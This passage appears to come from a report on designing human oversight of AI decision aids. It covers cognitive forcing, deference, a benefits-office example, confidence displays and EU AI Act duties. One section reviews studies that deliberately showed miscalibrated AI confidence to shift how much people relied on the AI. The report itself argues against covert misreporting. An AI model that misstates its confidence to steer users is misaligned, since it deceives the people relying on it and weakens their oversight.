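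### Steps that make people think first

Asking people to answer first is one example of cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they see or accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a requirement to consider an alternative diagnosis as early forms.

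Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps. The 199 people in their analysis looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. In the ordinary designs, they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

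When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people chose it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without any AI chose the right one 49% of the time, so the forcing designs prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy that the AI's wrong suggestions caused.

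The forcing designs didn't improve performance overall. Across all meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals. By a rough calculation, forcing lowered people's success on the meals where it was right from about 72% to 67%, which suggests that people also rejected more of the AI's correct answers.

The experiment found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than waiting. However, each design may have had too few participants to reveal a difference.

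People found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Among people who said they enjoy demanding mental work, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance when choosing an ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant.

*Who Does What?* (2026), a more recent paper on the roles people assign to language models in decisions, notes that some studies have found forcing can worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. A step that makes people think at first may become one they click through without thinking after many repetitions, as may have happened with Claude Code's permission requests.

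### Same mode, different deference

People in Li and colleagues' advisor mode also answered first, but they adopted the AI's answer in at least 62% of disagreements, compared with about 5% for the veterinary radiologists who answered first. The tasks, the AIs and the people's expertise all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the interface alone. But in the logic experiment, where people had the same questions and the same kind of AI, leaving out the AI's stated answer reduced switching to wrong advice from 56% to 37%.

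It is therefore hard to predict how much people will defer to an AI just from knowing that it is an advisor. The experiments on order and content can't show whether the mode itself has an effect, because none of them included peer or decision-maker mode. But a comparison of modes could come out either way, depending on which version of each mode the researchers chose. For example, if supervisors of an AI decision-maker privately accepted 45% of its wrong answers on the same logic questions, they would seem less deferential than people whose advisor stated its answer, but more deferential than people whose advisor left it out.

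## Choosing a mode and designing the interface

Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 claims a month and wants an AI to screen them. On past claims, the AI was right 90% of the time. It recommended paying 750 claims, of which 680 were valid, and refusing 250, of which 220 were invalid. (All figures about this office are invented.)

No experiment has compared deference across the three modes, so the office can't tell from existing research which mode would lead its caseworkers to defer the right amount. It can start by considering the consequences of each kind of mistake.

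### Which mistake costs more

The harm from over-reliance depends on what the AI recommends. A caseworker who follows a wrong recommendation to refuse a claim leaves an entitled person without money, while one who follows a wrong recommendation to pay only loses the office some money. Under-reliance has the opposite pattern, because rejecting a correct recommendation to refuse wastes money and rejecting a correct recommendation to pay harms the claimant. The office should therefore want caseworkers to defer less to recommendations to refuse than to recommendations to pay.

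Suppose the office's leaders judge that refusing a valid claim is five times as bad as paying an invalid one. If the AI decided everything, its 30 wrong refusals and 70 wrong payments a month would add up to 30 × 5 + 70 = 220 units of harm, where one unit is the harm of one wrong payment. Now suppose caseworkers review every recommendation and overrule 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

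| | Reviewing refusals | Reviewing payments |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 9 of 30 | 21 of 70 |
| Right recommendations overruled | 11 of 220 | 34 of 680 |
| Cost avoided | 9 × 5 = 45 | 21 × 1 = 21 |
| Cost added | 11 × 1 = 11 | 34 × 5 = 170 |

The same caseworkers improve the refusals and make the payments much worse. With costs added, the earlier condition for a useful veto, where *h* is the share of wrong recommendations overruled and *f* the share of right ones, becomes:

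h ÷ f > (right recommendations × cost of overruling one) ÷ (wrong recommendations × cost of following one)

The right-hand side is about 1.5 for refusals (220 ÷ 150) and about 49 for payments (3,400 ÷ 70). The office would have to measure *h* and *f* for its own staff.

The costs also mean that refusing a single claim is better only if the claim is more than five-sixths (about 83%) likely to be invalid. If the AI is 80% confident that a claim is invalid, it probably is, but the office should still pay it or investigate further.

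### Which mode fits

These numbers support using different modes for payments and refusals. The AI could decide payments, with caseworkers checking a random sample to see whether its accuracy has slipped. For refusals, it could act as an advisor, so that nobody loses money until a caseworker has decided. The office would need to check that data protection law allows the AI to decide payments.

Peer mode is less suitable if the caseworkers alone are right on, say, 75% of claims. An overconfident caseworker could then overturn many correct answers, and a hesitant one who had noticed something the AI missed would be overruled. Peer mode would be more attractive if the caseworkers and the AI were about equally accurate and tended to make different mistakes. The evidence for this comes mainly from pairs of people doing visual tasks, so it is only a rough guide to benefit claims.

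### Whether caseworkers answer first

For refusals, caseworkers should record their own decision before they see the AI's. The experiments on order and cognitive forcing suggest that this makes people accept less of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. That tradeoff is worthwhile for refusals when a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong payment, but not for payments.

The evidence is moderate at best, and little of it comes from people doing their own jobs. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. But first answers also show the office how often its caseworkers change their minds.

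### Whether and how to show the AI's confidence

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people income predictions from an AI that was right 75% of the time, and showed about half of them the AI's confidence. Those who saw it over-relied less and under-relied more, and the two groups' accuracy did not detectably differ. The researchers suggest that the number made people notice the AI's uncertainty. This trade-off, too, suits refusals better than payments, although the evidence is one experiment with 20 profiles.

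A confidence score alone may have little influence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict switching, and that its effect varied considerably with the quality of the AI's explanation. However, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations made people more confident while their accuracy stayed at about 49%, far below the AI's 76%.

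If caseworkers answer first, the office can also show them a more informative confidence figure. Suppose the AI advises refusing 100 claims, each with 80% confidence, and is right about 80 of them. Caseworkers had also decided to refuse 50 of these claims, of which 46 were invalid. They had decided to pay the other 50, of which 34 were invalid. The office could accurately display 92% confidence for the first group and 68% for the second. These figures fall on opposite sides of the 83% standard, so caseworkers would know which claims to investigate.

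This is a simple case of multicalibration, which means the AI's confidence matches its accuracy within each group of cases and not just overall. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that multicalibration lets a rational person reach the best decisions when the cases are grouped by people's own confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea with 703 people playing an online card game, and adjusting the AI's confidence in this way improved their decisions.

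A follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), argues that a good fit between people's confidence and the AI's also makes it easier to learn when to follow the AI. "Alignment" in these titles means this fit, not people's confidence drifting toward the AI's. The theory is strong, but a card game is much simpler than a benefit claim. The office would also need records of both confidence levels for many past claims.

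### Should overconfident people get a less confident AI?

Li and colleagues propose tailoring the AI's confidence to the user. For example, they suggest that working with a less confident AI could help overconfident people become better calibrated. The AI in their experiment was more confident than most participants, but an AI that was less confident than them on average might have reduced their overconfidence.

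They don't specify where the less confident AI would come from. The office could choose another honestly calibrated system, or keep its current one and display lower numbers.

Replacing the current AI with a less confident one would be honest, but it would lead to more wrong recommendations. A calibrated AI's average confidence equals its accuracy, so one that averages 70% confidence is wrong 30% of the time. Switching to it would raise the number of wrong recommendations from 100 to 300 a month. The office could limit the harm by using the weaker system only for training on closed claims. It could also train people on difficult claims, where its current AI accurately reports lower confidence. Both ideas would need testing.

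#### The case for misreporting

The best evidence that a less confident display can help comes from *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). In this preregistered experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were a type that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 images with feedback giving the right answer, then 100 with an AI's prediction after each judgement, then 180 with neither.

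All three groups worked with the same AI, which was about 94% accurate, but each saw a different display. One saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were either at most 10% or at least 90% on over 80% of the images. The third saw only the predicted cell type.

Only the cautious display improved people's later unaided calibration, reducing their expected calibration error by 0.046 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.063). People who saw it became less extreme in general, but were no better than the other groups at telling which cells deserved more certainty.

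Unlike the income experiment, this one varied the AI's confidence while holding its accuracy constant. It supports the proposal to use a less confident AI, but it casts some doubt on the idea that people simply match an AI's confidence. Answers in the group that saw the more extreme, recalibrated probabilities did not become more extreme, although almost half of initial answers were already within 10 points of 0% or 100%. The experiment tested people within a single session and did not measure deference.

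There is also a case for overstating an AI's confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) modelled how people respond to advice and used the model to choose how much to overstate the confidence shown with it. People's final answers were more accurate when they saw the overstated confidence (p = 0.009 for the US and UK participants combined). The advice was more accurate than unaided people on all four tasks, so making people follow it more was likely to help. The researchers accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

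People misjudge probabilities when they make choices, in ways that prospect theory describes. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when a calibrated model's probabilities were adjusted in advance to correct for this.

These arguments support different designs. An office would lower the number to teach modesty or raise it to get more deference now.

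#### The case against

Understating an AI's confidence makes people use it less. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to recognise cities in photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and randomly varied the average confidence it displayed.

| Average confidence displayed | Adoption rate for the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy after advice |
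|---|---|---|
| 60%, too low | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, calibrated | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, too high | 70% | 7.2 points |

Both kinds of misreporting reduced the benefit of the advice. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers disclosed the miscalibration and gave feedback. About three-quarters of people recognised it, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less and used too little of its advice.

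The finding about overstated confidence appears to contradict that of Vodrahalli and colleagues, possibly because extra deference helps more when the AI is much better than the person, as it was on some of their tasks.

An understated number could therefore backfire with overconfident caseworkers, who already reject too much good advice, by giving them another reason to do so. It might eventually lower their self-confidence and make them more willing to defer, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

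The effect of misreported confidence on reliance may also wear off. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI's answer was right, using only its confidence, and gave them feedback each time. People learned to correct for the bias over 50 trials, with accuracy rising from 62% to 88% for an underconfident AI and from 55% to 87% for an overconfident one. The task was unusually easy to learn, because the confidence values separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. The experiment also doesn't show whether an AI's influence on people's self-confidence would fade at the same rate.

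A benefits office has a further reason to avoid misreporting, because its records affect people's rights. If it displays 60% for a refusal when the AI's record supports 90%, a claimant could cite the false number on appeal. A claimant may also lose an argument they should have won if the office displays 90% when the correct figure is 60%.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* rejects covert misreporting. It recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any adjustment made for teaching. The disclosure experiment suggests that disclosure could reduce trust in the AI somewhat, but that matters less on a training screen than on a live claim. The office should therefore show the calibrated probability on live claims and use a cautious display only in clearly labelled training, if at all.

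### Showing people how accurate they are

Designers can also calibrate people's self-confidence without changing the AI's. Ma and colleagues compared three methods with 241 people who made income predictions alone:

- **Thinking the opposite:** before rating their confidence, people named features that favoured the other answer and gave the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- **Betting:** people could stake up to 10 coins on each answer.
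- **Calibration feedback:** people first judged 20 extra profiles, learning each time whether they were right and whether they had been too confident. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

Thinking the opposite and feedback both improved calibration compared with no intervention, but betting did not. Thinking the opposite was more mentally demanding. People who received no intervention were the worst calibrated. They still rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and thinking-the-opposite groups rated theirs, so caseworkers who need this training may not ask for it.

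In a further experiment, 117 people worked with an AI, and about half had the feedback session first. That group gave more accurate first and final answers and under-relied on the AI less, but its over-reliance and switch fraction did not detectably change. People in that group also sided more often with whichever party was more confident, which led to more errors when the AI's confidence was misleading.

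This is good evidence that the session helps people decide, but weaker evidence that it improves how they defer to the AI. When the AI is right, Ma and colleagues count every wrong final answer as under-reliance, so better first answers can lower the figure even if people defer no differently. A stricter measure, accuracy when the person and the AI initially disagreed, did not improve significantly. The feedback group had also practised on 20 extra profiles.

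Feedback is easy enough to add that it's worth including, but it doesn't solve the office's main problem, which is people accepting wrong refusals. It also doesn't guarantee that caseworkers open the file. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, neither people's confidence in themselves nor their confidence in the system predicted more checking.

The office must also find out which decisions were right. Appeals are a skewed sample because they miss wrongly refused claimants who never appeal. It would be better to have senior staff decide a random sample of claims again, without seeing the first decision or the AI's recommendation.

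### Keeping the veto in use

A caseworker who approves dozens of correct refusals in a row may stop reading them, as users of coding agents seem to do with permission requests. The office can limit how many refusals one person reviews in a session and make overruling a refusal as easy as approving it. If it requires written reasons, it should require them for both decisions.

The office can also mix closed claims that carry a deliberately wrong recommendation in with the live ones, and tell caseworkers immediately after each one whether they caught the mistake. Staff should know in advance that the office does this, and no live claim should depend on the result. Managers can then reward people for catching errors instead of for speed. The support for these measures is indirect, because it comes from how the approval habit seems to develop and not from trials of the measures.

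Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are generally high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
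- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Secretly altering confidence numbers would be hard to reconcile with the duty to let people interpret the output correctly. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A caseworker could know about automation bias, be able to overrule the system, and still approve nearly every wrong refusal. Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

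These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Testing the design

The office shouldn't assume that a design which worked elsewhere will work for its staff. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions made reliance more appropriate in seven and less appropriate in five, and had no clear effect in six.

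Suppose the office wants to compare advisor and decision-maker modes for refusals, using closed claims. In both modes, caseworkers answer privately before and after seeing the AI's answer, so the office can compare switch fractions.

If the office expects 60% in one mode and 50% in the other, the number of disagreements it needs in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 385

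The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The office would need about 513 per mode to compare each pair of the three modes at a stricter level of 5% ÷ 3 per comparison.

The formula assumes that disagreements are independent, but they may not be, since one caseworker may reject everything. If each caseworker contributes *m* disagreements and the correlation between two from the same person is *r*, the office should multiply the required total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 10 disagreements each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each mode needs 1,078 disagreements, which requires 108 caseworkers. A small office could have everyone use both modes in random order, but the first mode may affect how they behave in the second.

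Seeding errors makes it practical to study over-reliance separately. The AI is wrong on 12% of its refusals. If caseworkers initially disagree with half of those, the office would need about 6,400 refusals per mode to collect 385 disagreements with a wrong AI. Seeding enough errors to raise the share of wrong refusals to 30% cuts this to about 2,600. But more errors make the AI look less reliable, so caseworkers may defer less than they would at work. The seeded errors should also resemble the AI's real ones, because people may easily spot a random reversal but miss a plausible mistake.

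After working with the AI, caseworkers should judge new claims without it. The white-blood-cell experiment is a useful model because its unaided stage repeated some images to measure how consistently each person judged them. The office could add a second unaided test a few weeks later to see which effects last. Both tests should include the kinds of claims the AI tends to get wrong, such as those from people with irregular working hours.

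#### Showing that two modes are equivalent

To show that the modes are equivalent, the office needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference wouldn't be enough. The test uses a margin, which is the largest difference the office would accept in either direction. The modes count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

The office has to set the margin before seeing the data, because any result looks like equivalence if the margin is wide enough. Otherwise, an office that finds an interval from −4 to 12 points could then choose a margin of 15 points and claim equivalence.

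The margin should reflect how a difference between the modes would affect claimants. If the AI wrongly recommends refusal 30 times a month, and caseworkers follow those recommendations 10 percentage points more often in one mode than in the other, three more entitled people would go without money each month. If the office accepts a 10-point margin, and the true switch fraction is 55% in both modes, it needs about 424 independent disagreements per mode for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With a 5-point margin, it needs about 1,700.
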